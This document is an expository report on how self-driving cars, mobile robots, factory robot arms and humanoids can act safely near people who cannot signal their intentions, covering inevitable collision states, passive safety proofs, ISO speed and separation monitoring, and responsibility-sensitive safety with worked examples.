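# Safe behavior for AI agents around people who cannot signal their intentions

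## The problem of acting near people who cannot say what they will do

Driverless cars, mobile robots and autonomous software all have to work near people whose plans are unknown. Most of the formal work on this problem comes from road traffic and robotics. In a simple example, a driverless car travels at 30 km/h along a residential street, beside a row of parked cars. Ahead, a child stands at the kerb in a gap between two parked cars, about a meter and a half from the driverless car's path. The child may be waiting for the car to pass, may be about to run after a ball, or may not have decided anything. The car has a second or two to choose its speed, and it cannot determine which of these is true in that time.

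At 30 km/h the car covers 8.3 meters every second. If its brakes take half a second to engage and then slow it by 6 meters per second every second, which is firm braking on a dry road, it needs about 10 meters to stop. A child who runs at 3 meters per second is in front of the car half a second after setting off. So for the last 10 meters before it reaches the child, a little more than a second of driving, the car cannot be sure of stopping in time if the child runs out, and the child's safety depends on the child staying put. Slowing to 5 km/h would cut the stopping distance to less than a meter. But another child may be standing unseen behind any of the parked cars, so the same reasoning would keep the car at that speed for the whole street and every street like it.

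In this report, an *agent* is a machine that acts, such as a car, a robot, or a software system that edits files or sends payments. A person's *intent* is what they are about to do or are trying to achieve, as distinct from what anyone can observe. The car can measure the child's position, height and speed, but not whether the child plans to cross. An *opaque person* is someone whose intent the agent can neither observe nor ask about in the time available. How opaque someone is depends as much on the agent and the moment as on the person. The same child is much less opaque to a parent holding the child's hand.

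A *worst-case assumption* is a bound on what another person might do, which the agent uses to plan. A car might assume only that a child will not run faster than 3 meters per second, or it might make the much stronger assumption that the child will stay at the kerb until the car has passed. In general, the more behavior a safety rule allows for in other people, the less freedom to act, or *permissiveness*, it leaves the agent. The car has to crawl under the weaker assumption but may drive on at 30 km/h under the stronger one.

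### Why a person cannot signal

People may be unable to signal their intentions for different reasons, and a remedy for one does not help with another. A pedestrian behind a parked van may be willing to wave, but a self-driving car cannot detect the wave. The car needs a better view or a lower speed. Someone walking with their back to the car and headphones on does not know there is anything to signal about. A horn may alert them, but a software agent editing a shared document at night has no equivalent way to alert a sleeping colleague who depends on the document.

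Young children, and adults who are drunk, confused or unconscious, pose a harder problem. A four-year-old who looks straight at the car and waves may not stay where they are. Better cameras don't help, because even a clearly detected wave gives little information about what the child will do next.

In other cases the person is able and willing to signal, but the person and the agent lack a shared way to communicate. A raised hand, for example, can mean "stop", "go ahead" or "thank you". *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) examines how a vision-language model, software that interprets images and answers in text, misread pedestrians' gestures in recorded encounters with vehicles. The errors were associated with how visible the gesture was, what else the pedestrian was doing, the context of the encounter and the surrounding conditions. Communication from the car to the pedestrian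 is also poor, since a driverless car can't nod as a human driver would.

Finally, there may be no time for the person to answer. People need about a second to notice a question and begin to respond. In that time, a car at 30 km/h travels most of its stopping distance, and a software agent may finish its whole task. These conditions often occur together. For example, a child at the kerb may be three years old, half hidden and looking the other way.

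### What the agent loses without signals

When two drivers meet on a narrow lane, one can flash the headlights to let the other through. This works because the offer and the acceptance both happen before either car commits to a move. The child at the kerb cannot make such an agreement with a car in the second or so that matters, because a promise requires someone who understands it and can keep it, and a question requires an answer before the action it concerns. The child may well see the car and wait, but the car cannot secure that cooperation in advance or check that it has it. If the car relies on the child to wait, it is making an assumption about the child.

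Facing an adversary is different, because the agent can take the person's intent to cause a crash as given and plan against the most harmful move open to them. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) takes a similar approach. It proves collision-avoidance properties for robots among obstacles that may move in any manner below a known top speed, and it allows for other moving agents that actively try to cause a collision. An agent could treat the child in the same way, but it would then have to move at the crawl worked out above, because the most harmful move open to a child at the kerb is always to run. It would also misjudge the child, who does not want to be hit and will probably stand still.

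The agent also cannot ask the child what they will do. A warehouse robot that is unsure which way a worker means to go can stop, ask, and wait a few seconds for an answer. Stopping helps the car much less, because the child may go on standing in the street and be just as hard to predict.

### How much road users tell each other

Observation of ordinary traffic suggests that adults, like the child, rarely nod, wave or catch each other's eye. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, recorded how pedestrians and drivers dealt with each other at six crossing places without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich, in November and December 2017. Two observers stood near the road, one watching the pedestrian and the other the driver, and called out each movement, glance and signal as it happened. Of 989 observations,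 701 were interactions, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.

In those interactions, the observers noted no honking and two drivers who flashed their lights. About 4% of the drivers whose hands they could record made a gesture, as did about 6% of the pedestrians. However, 89% of the pedestrians looked toward the approaching vehicle. At the Leeds and Athens intersections, nearly four in ten pedestrians did not stop before crossing, so drivers there could not rely on a pause at the kerb.

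A pedestrian's look at an approaching car is weak evidence of intent to cross, because nearly all pedestrians look. *Agreeing To Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) analyzed more than 650 samples of pedestrian behavior selected from about 240 hours of driving. At crosswalks without signals, pedestrians looked at the approaching car in more than 90% of cases. Whether they then crossed depended on other factors, including the time left before the car would reach them, the driver's reaction and the layout of the crossing.

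Eye contact with drivers, which road-safety advice often recommends, is hard to make. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 meters, in nine kinds of light. They asked half of the participants whether they could see a driver and the other half where the driver was looking. At 15 meters, 91% of the answers about the driver's gaze were "I can't see". Yet 66% of the participants had said beforehand that they try to make eye contact when they cross. Still photographs on a home screen only crudely reproduce the view from a street, but the gap between what participants said they try to do and what they could see is large. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that pedestrians judge by the car's motion and afterwards attribute that judgment to eye contact.

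Lee and colleagues worked almost entirely at sites with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and they avoided rush hour because individual encounters were too hard to follow then. They warned that people might signal more at lower speeds, and members of the same team later found that they do. Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, watched 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a station car park in Leeds, where vehicles mostly moved at under 25 km/h. Pedestrians used their hands in 17% of the encounters and drivers in 12%, often to say thank you. Those rates are about three times as high as in the earlier study, but most people still made no hand gesture. When the pedestrian did not look toward the driver, 15 of 23 drivers slowed down without stopping. When the pedestrian did look, only 12 of 43 did so, and the rest either kept their speed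 or stopped completely. Human drivers also seem to hedge when they cannot tell what a person will do.

More recent work from the United States qualifies the picture further. *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) examined video of drivers who yielded to pedestrians and found more gestures where the right of way was ambiguous than where rules settled it. Drivers gestured to sort out who should go first, and pedestrians gestured to express thanks. *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) estimated from real encounters which features mattered to each party. Away from marked crossings, these were distance and mutual gaze. *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* (Lee and Domeyer) reports a study by Pipkorn and colleagues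 in which drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of American encounters.

That 60% mostly doesn't contradict the European figures, because Pipkorn and colleagues counted movement and gaze as cues along with waving. Road users exchange a good deal of information, mainly through how they move. Explicit signals become more frequent as the parties get closer, according to Lee and Domeyer, but that is when a machine has the least time to use them. Movement is an especially poor signal for the child at the kerb, because the first step into the road is both the signal and the danger. There is also little direct evidence on children. Lee and colleagues judged only 12 of their roughly 700 pedestrians to be under 13.

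### Why no action is absolutely safe

An agent that cannot learn what people will do may have no action that is safe whatever they do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows that this is the case on a road. It calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. In its example, a car on a highway with other vehicles on every side has no such action. If the car brakes, the vehicle behind may hit it. If it speeds up or steers away, it gets closer to another vehicle. If it carries on, any nearby vehicle can still swerve into it.

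Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car cannot avoid getting boxed in on highways with more than two lanes, and that a rule against it would amount to staying in the parking lot. Better sensors and faster computers would not change this, because the argument requires only that other drivers be physically able to do something foolish. The problem also arises well beyond highways. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, a moving obstacle can run into a robot that is already standing still, and a child can run into the side of a stationary car.

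Any agent that moves among people relies on some assumption about what they will do, even if its designers never wrote it down. Human drivers do the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. They argue that a driver who allowed for the extreme worst case from everyone else could not drive at all, so drivers allow for a reasonable worst case. The goal then changes from never being in an accident to never causing one, while taking enough care to compensate for the reasonable mistakes of others. Their model, *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), turns five common-sense driving rules into formulas on this basis. Showing that drivers cannot allow for the extreme worst case does not settle which mistakes count as reasonable, a question that matters greatly for the safety of a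 child beside a road.

### Too little caution and too much

An agent that assumes too much good behavior will injure people. A driverless car that assumes children will wait will sooner or later meet one who does not. This risk concerns regulators, who in November 2026 opened a query into 2,895 Waymo driverless vehicles over school bus violations, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

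Extra caution has drawbacks and can even reduce safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car designed never to affect other drivers. It changes lanes only when the gap is large enough for everyone else to continue undisturbed, so in dense traffic it may wait indefinitely. If it also assumes no limit on how hard the vehicle in front can brake, it has to treat every vehicle ahead as already stopped. The researchers expect such driving to block traffic and confuse nearby human drivers. Mitsch and colleagues note that a robot that stops when in doubt may do so where others can no longer avoid hitting it. In a dense crowd, a cautious planner may classify every path as unsafe and keep the robot from moving at all, a failure known as the freezing robot problem.

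A self-driving car can endanger a child at the kerb by being either too confident or too cautious. It might pass at full speed because its designers assumed that children wait. It might also stop in the middle of the street for no reason that the drivers behind it can see, and an impatient driver could pull out around it just as the child decides to cross.

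## Keeping the ability to stop before contact

A car or robot can protect a person without knowing their intent, such as whether a child at the kerb wants to cross, as long as it knows how fast the person can move. The person's top speed limits where they could be in one or two seconds, and the car or robot has to be able to stop before they could reach it.

### Inevitable collision states

A moving machine can lose the ability to avoid a collision well before it touches anything. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on motion planning, gives the example of a vehicle traveling at 100 km/h toward a large wall 2 meters away. No braking or steering can prevent the crash. Fraichard and Asama named this situation in *Inevitable collision states*. A machine is in an *inevitable collision state* if every path it could follow from there eventually leads to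 a collision.

*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) puts the definition in symbols. Let Γ(x) be the set of all paths that the machine can physically follow from its present state x. Then x is an inevitable collision state if

for every path η in Γ(x), there is a point s at which η(s) lies in a forbidden region.

A single collision-free path from state x is therefore enough to make a collision avoidable. As the machine speeds up, a collision becomes unavoidable from more states, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 6 meters per second squared and cannot steer away from a wall will hit it if the wall is less than 16 centimeters away at 5 km/h, or less than 64 meters away at 100 km/h.

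A wall is an easy case because it doesn't move. For a moving obstacle, the definition depends on where the obstacle will go, and nobody can know that for a person who cannot signal their intentions. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) accept that absolute safety is generally unattainable and settle for *passive safety*, which guarantees that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. The robot must then avoid any state from which it would still be moving at impact, however it braked.

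### Static and passive safety

Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety and three related guarantees for a robot that drives forward along curves. The robot makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, but it may do anything else only if it could still brake in time at the next decision. If no new move passes this test, the robot brakes along its current curve, which passed the test one decision earlier, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. They checked the proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The proofs cover any navigation software whose choices pass the test, for any values of speed, braking and delay.

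The simplest guarantee, *static safety*, assumes that obstacles never move. The robot needs enough room for its delay and braking distance, and it is to blame for every collision, since nothing else could have caused one.

Passive safety allows obstacles to move in any direction and to turn at any moment, up to a known top speed V. The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance d from every obstacle satisfies

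d > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power and A its greatest acceleration. Suppose the robot and a person both move at 1 meter per second, and the robot can brake and accelerate at 1 meter per second squared and decides every 0.05 seconds. The first term is the robot's braking distance, 0.5 meters. The second is how far the person can come toward the robot while it brakes, 1 meter. The last term covers the delay of up to ε seconds in which the robot may be speeding up while the person approaches. The robot must then brake off the extra speed too, hence the factor A/b + 1. This term adds 0.2 meters, for a total of 1.70 meters, most of which is needed because of what the person might do. (The paper's table of examples gives 0.61 meters for this case, which is the distance for stationary obstacles.)

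Allowing for the person's movement slows the robot considerably. With 1.25 meters of clearance in a corridor, this robot may drive at up to 1.48 meters per second among stationary obstacles, but only 0.77 among people who can walk at 1 meter per second. In a doorway with 25 centimeters of clearance, the limits are 0.61 and 0.12 meters per second. If the robot's acceleration, braking power and delay are all doubled, and the obstacles move twice as fast, it is not allowed through the doorway at all.

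A robot with less reliable hardware also needs more distance. Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of the condition for a robot that knows its position or speed only roughly, and for one whose brakes may underperform. An error in position adds directly to the required distance. If the brakes might deliver only half their power, the required distance in the example rises from 1.70 meters to 3.30.

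The condition above assumes that the robot and the person might head straight for each other. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a less strict version, in which the person must be too far from the robot's *path* to reach it before the robot has stopped. The car passing the child fails this test at any speed, because the child can reach its path in the half second before the brakes engage. Even a very slow car could still be moving when the child ran into its side. If the brakes engaged in a tenth of a second, the car could pass at about 8.6 km/h.

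### Leaving room for the other party

Under passive safety, the robot is to blame only for collisions that happen while it is moving. If everyone followed this rule, nobody would collide. If only the robot follows it, the robot can come to rest directly in front of someone who cannot stop, which Mitsch and colleagues describe as letting the robot "go kamikaze".

Suppose the robot from the worked example pulls out of a side corridor toward the path of a cyclist riding at 5 meters per second. Passive safety requires 6.1 meters of separation, which is enough for the robot to brake to a stop just before the cyclist arrives. But a cyclist who takes a second to react and then brakes at 3 meters per second squared needs 9.2 meters to stop, so the cyclist hits the stationary robot even though the robot satisfied passive safety.

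*Passive friendly safety* repairs this by adding the other party's stopping distance to the required separation:

V²/(2b_o) + τ·V,

where b_o is the weakest braking to expect of the other party and τ is their longest reaction time. For the cyclist this adds the 9.2 meters, so the robot must keep 15.3 meters away. The proof is harder because it has two parts. Every choice open to the robot must keep it safe, and once the robot has stopped, the other party must have at least one way to stop without a collision. If they have that room and do not use it, the blame is theirs.

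The friendlier guarantee therefore depends on knowing more about the person. A top speed holds whether or not the person is paying attention, because it depends mostly on bodies and machines, but a longest reaction time holds only for someone who has noticed the robot. A pedestrian with their back turned and headphones on may never react, and a three-year-old may react by running forward. The proof doesn't cover such people, though the extra room still helps by giving them or someone else more time.

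Mitsch and colleagues introduce another guarantee, *passive orientation safety*, for robots that cannot see all around them. Under ordinary passive safety, a person close behind the robot forces it to stop, even if driving on would take it away from them. Passive orientation safety makes the robot responsible only for what it can see. The robot must keep the passive-safety distance from everyone in its field of view, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its curve. Under this guarantee, someone who starts outside that area and then runs into the robot is responsible for the collision.

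This rule suits lanes, where a driver approaching from behind can see the robot and judge where it will go. It is weaker in open spaces, where two robots with narrow forward vision, driving side by side, may still collide when their paths cross. It suits residential streets even less, because stopping within the visible area protects a child already standing just beyond it but doesn't allow for one who runs in from outside. If a parked van limits the view in the same way as a narrow sensor, a hidden child who runs out is at fault under the rule.

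### Proving that a safe robot can still arrive

A robot that never moves satisfies all of these conditions, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved *liveness* properties, which guarantee that something good eventually happens. In the first, a robot in an empty, straight lane has to enter a goal region around a waypoint and stop before leaving it. It can do this only if it approaches slowly enough for the region's size. With the brakes and delay of the worked example, a robot approaching at half a meter per second needs a region about 15 centimeters long.

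In the second proof, the robot crosses an intersection while another vehicle may cross its path. It goes first if it would clear the crossing even if the other vehicle accelerated, and it passes behind if it would miss the other vehicle even at that vehicle's slowest speed. Otherwise it relies on passive safety and waits. These two proofs show that some sequence of choices lets the robot succeed. Mitsch and colleagues then added deadlines and proved that a suitably restricted robot succeeds whichever permitted choices it makes. For a waypoint, the deadline must allow time to accelerate, drive there and stop, plus one reaction delay.

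Unlike the safety proofs, the intersection proof assumes that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because one that parked on the crossing could block the robot forever. Assuming a top speed for others is enough for the robot to avoid causing harm, but to make progress it must also assume that they will not stand in its way, which it cannot do among many people. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found that in a crowd the set of possible inevitable collision states becomes so large that the robot has to stop and wait too often. They replaced the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability of collision, and so gave up the guarantee.

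### Speed and separation monitoring in factories

Factories apply similar reasoning to robot arms that work near people without a fence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the method in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. It is one of four ways of sharing a workspace that *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists from the specification. In the other three, the robot halts under monitoring, a worker guides it by hand, or the robot limits the force of any contact. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot may keep moving while a person is nearby, provided that the gap between them stays above a *protective separation distance*. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as

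S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic values for a small robot arm that moves toward a person at up to 0.3 meters per second, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15. The researchers assumed that the person approaches at no more than 0.8 meters per second because the workspace was small. The usual assumption for a walking person, 1.6 meters per second, comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective equipment. The table gives the distance in centimeters at both speeds, for an arm that slows down evenly.

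| Term | What it covers | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 18.4 | 36.8 |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it reacts | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| C | How far a hand may intrude before the sensor detects it | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 2.0 | 2.0 |
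| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 35.1 | 53.5 |

The first three terms serve the same purpose as the passive-safety condition, and the others allow for imperfect sensing. The following distance in RSS, the driving model introduced earlier, also adds up reaction and braking distances. The robot's movement accounts for less than 5 centimeters, so the result depends mainly on the speed that the designers assume for the person. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that ISO 13855 uses 2.0 meters per second for a reaching hand or arm. At that speed the distance is 63 centimeters, nearly double the distance at 0.8 meters per second. A worker who runs or stumbles toward the arm may exceed all three speeds.

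*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes how a working cell applies the method. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at normal speed when both fields are empty. As a worker crosses the warning field, the arm slows in proportion to the remaining distance to the protective field, and it stops when the worker enters that field. If the boundaries were 0.5 and 1.5 meters away, the arm would run at half speed when a worker was 1 meter away.

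Manufacturers would like fewer stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard monitoring treats the person's velocity as constant, so it poorly predicts how close the person and robot will come and halts the robot unnecessarily. The paper's controller also uses the person's measured acceleration, and calculates how close the two would come if the robot made its worst-case stop. Of the two versions compared, the one that adjusts the arm's speed and limits how far it strays from its planned path had a 63% lower mean path error. However, the controller relies more heavily on what the person is doing now, and a worker who is standing still and then lunges has no acceleration to measure until the lunge begins.

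Speed and separation monitoring recently moved from a supplementary document, ISO/TS 15066, into the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the main standard. The 2011 edition did not address the collaborative robots that were then starting to enter factories, and ISO/TS 15066 filled that gap five years later. The 2025 edition includes much of that specification. Part 2, on complete robot installations, covers speed and separation monitoring in section 5.14.5 and gives the formulas in Annex L. The annex is normative, so an installation must follow it to conform to the standard.

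Factories suit this method unusually well. Employers decide who comes in and can train them, and a robot arm that waits for someone to walk past loses only a few seconds of work. ISO 10218 does not extend the method to the street. Hartmann and colleagues note that Part 1 excludes household products and service robots that interact with the public.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Every method so far relies on a *fallback action*, which the agent can take when it can no longer continue safely. Mitsch and colleagues use braking as the fallback for their robots. They describe ModelPlex, software that checks, while the robot runs, whether events still fit the assumptions in the proof. If a person moves faster than the assumed top speed, for example, ModelPlex can make the robot stop. Stopping does not restore the guarantee, because the person may already be too close, but it reduces the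 robot's contribution to any impact.

A fallback action is useful only if it leaves people safer than carrying on would. A car that stops on a railway crossing is still in danger, and pulling over can be worse than staying still. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and then dragged them while pulling over. Some machines, such as fixed-wing aircraft in flight, cannot stop at all, so *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* uses "safe periodic sets", paths such as circles that the aircraft can repeat indefinitely without hitting the ground.

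Humanoid robots that balance on two legs are a harder case, because people will work right beside them. Conventional machine safety treats a machine without power as safe, because a press or a robot arm that loses power comes to a harmless standstill. Engineers call the immediate removal of power a Stop Category 0. But a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the *fail-passive gap*. To be safe, such a robot must stand still and keep its balance, so its motors, sensors and balancing software must keep working during the emergency.

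Ding and colleagues found the gap by building conventional safety equipment around a small humanoid, a Unitree G1, that moved one-inch cubes between two stations along a conveyor. A light curtain guarded the open side of the cell, which measured about 3 by 1.5 meters. If anyone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to halt and stand. The robot was also designed to stand still if it lost the connection, and it could not resume until an operator reset the system.

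Engineers can certify equipment of this kind up to the point where the command leaves the controller. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, the detection stage has an estimated rate of about one dangerous failure per billion hours, and the controller stage about one per 200 million. The system then cuts the power with two switches, whose failure rate engineers can also calculate. The humanoid has no such switches. It depends on a balancing program running on a computer that nobody has rated for safety, and engineers have no failure rate for it. A robot may also be unable to stop at once in the middle of a step, when only one foot is on the ground.

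One response is to require the robot to preserve its ability to stop as it walks. Ding and colleagues cite a system in which a neural network estimates, moment by moment, whether the robot could still stop safely, and hands control to a fallback program before that becomes impossible. This applies the idea behind inevitable collision states to falling. But the network gives only a degree of confidence, whereas Mitsch and colleagues could prove that their robot's brakes were enough.

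ISO is developing a standard for balancing robots. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from a British trade association, invited comments on the original proposal until 12 April 2025. By June 2026, ISO was consulting on a committee draft of ISO 25785-1, a stage still well short of publication. The draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. A second part, on installing the robots in a workplace, will follow separately. Work on a European version began on 9 January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the project's entry at DIN, the German standards body.

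The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid that carries parcels along the child's street. For robots elsewhere, it refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

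## Responsibility-sensitive safety: a formal rule for defensive driving

A car on a highway can't keep as much clearance as a robot in a factory. At 25 meters per second (90 km/h), with firm but not emergency braking, it may need more than 70 meters to stop. Drivers often follow more closely than that because they expect that the car ahead can't stop instantly either. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) turns such expectations about other drivers into explicit assumptions and uses them to derive how much room a car must keep and when it must brake.

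### From the duty of care to five rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving in the United States, and assumed that people would accept driverless cars only if the chance were a thousand times smaller. To show statistically that its cars met this standard, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed its planning software. Simulation has a similar weakness, because a simulator that correctly predicts how people react to one style of driving may still be wrong about how they react to a new one.

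RSS sets rules for the car's decisions, which engineers can check directly. Courts decide case by case what the duty of care requires, and the answer changes with social norms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore offer RSS as only one interpretation of that duty, precise enough to program.

The researchers set three goals for the interpretation. It should be *sound*, meaning that it agrees with how people judge fault and that nobody would crash if everyone followed it. It should be *useful*, so that the car keeps up with traffic. It should be *efficiently verifiable*, so that engineers can prove that a car complies. This last goal is difficult because a harmless-looking action can lead to a crash much later. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017), Mobileye's chief executive and one of the creators of RSS, gives the example of an aggressive merge that makes the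 car behind brake, swerve into another lane and hit someone there.

The five common-sense rules behind the formulas are:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where the view is poor.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

### The safe following distance

To apply the first of these rules, a car needs to know how close is too close. Suppose that one car follows another along a single lane. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, but only at a moderate rate. The rear car must still be able to stop behind the front car, so the smallest safe gap is

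d_min = v_r·ρ + A·ρ²/2 + (v_r + A·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and A is its greatest acceleration. The rear car brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at b_f at most. The formula adds up how far the rear car travels before it stops, then subtracts how far the front car travels.

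The table shows the result for two cars traveling at 25 meters per second. The response time is half a second, and the rear car may accelerate at 0.3g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. The rear car brakes at 0.6g and the front car at 1g.

| Term | What it measures | Meters |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Rear car's travel during the response time, at its present speed | 12.5 |
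| A·ρ²/2 | Extra travel if it accelerates during that time | 0.4 |
| (v_r + A·ρ)²/(2b) | Rear car's braking distance from its new, higher speed | 59.5 |
| v_f²/(2b_f) | Front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | −31.9 |
| d_min | Smallest safe gap | 40.5 |

The rear car covers the 40.5-meter gap in 1.6 seconds. More than half of the gap allows for the front car braking harder than the rear car. If both braked at 0.6g, 19.3 meters would be enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 72.4 meters.

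The formula compares only where the two cars stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains why this is enough when the front car brakes harder. Because the front car loses speed more quickly, once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops. The gap may grow at first, but after that it only shrinks, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the cars are apart at both moments, they never touch. The argument does not work if the rear car brakes harder.

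### Proper response and the proof behind it

A situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the safe distance, and the moment it becomes so is the *danger threshold*. From that moment the rear car must make a *proper response*. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate harder than A. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than b_f.

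Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds properly never hits the car ahead. The proof moves from one safe moment to the next:

1. The rear car sets off with a safe gap.
2. If the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because the cars cannot touch without first getting too close.
3. If the gap stops being safe, then at the danger threshold it is still just large enough for the worst case. The proper response is the same behavior that the formula allows for, so the rear car cannot reach the front car while it is responding.
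4. The response ends when the gap is safe again, or when the rear car has stopped and waited for a safe gap. Either way, the rear car is back where it was in step 1 without having hit anything, and the argument starts again.

This guarantee requires the driver ahead only to avoid braking harder than b_f or driving backward, whatever that driver is planning. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* presents this as the value of planning for a worst case, since the car then does not need to estimate anyone's intentions.

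When there are several other cars on the road, an RSS car calculates its proper response to each one separately. Each response limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car stays within the strictest limit. This is quick to compute, and it means the proof can treat one pair of cars at a time.

Responsibility-sensitive safety works only because its limits can't contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an extra rule that would make a car speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. If the vehicle in front was also braking, the car would have to accelerate and brake at once. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. The basic rules therefore make the rear car responsible for the gap and give the front car no duty to get out of the rear car's way.

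### Neighboring lanes and crossing paths

Cars driving side by side have no lengthwise gap, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It must be large enough that if both cars drift toward each other during the response time and then straighten up, they still end up a small margin apart. The margin allows for the wobble of ordinary steering. If each car can gain or lose sideways speed at 1 meter per second squared, the response time is half a second and the margin is 10 centimeters, two cars driving straight need 60 centimeters between them. If one is already drifting toward the other at half a meter per second, they need about 1.2 meters.

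Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When a car cuts in a few meters ahead of another, the lengthwise distance is already unsafe, so the sideways distance becomes unsafe last. The car cutting in must therefore stop moving sideways, and it is responsible if it continues and they collide. If it merges with a safe gap behind it, the following car must then maintain that gap. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder.

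RSS applies the principle that "right of way is given, not taken" at junctions. It gives one route priority over the other, and a car without priority should be able to stop before it enters the other route. Sometimes it enters anyway, because its driver misjudged the gap or got stuck. If it is already in front, and the car with priority has room to stop behind it, the car with priority must stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car stuck in the middle of an intersection after its light has turned red. A driver who approaches on green may not drive into it.

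The rule may not assign blame the way people would. Suppose a car pulls out of a side road 80 meters ahead of a driver traveling at 25 meters per second. With the values above, the driver needs 72.4 meters to stop, so there is enough room. If the driver is looking at a phone and hits the car, the driver alone may be responsible, even though the other car took the driver's right of way. Mobileye acknowledges that people would often put some of the blame on the car that pulled out. It replies that RSS will never clear a driverless car that people would blame, because a driverless car with priority always yields when it has to. This reply doesn't cover a driverless car that pulls out in front of somebody else. RSS may clear that car when many people would not, which counts against the claim that the model is sound.

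### When the other driver does not respond

Proper response prevents a crash only if both parties follow it. If a neighboring car drifts into another car's lane and keeps coming, the second car meets its basic obligation by driving straight but will still be hit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add a duty to take evasive action, based on the last of the five rules.

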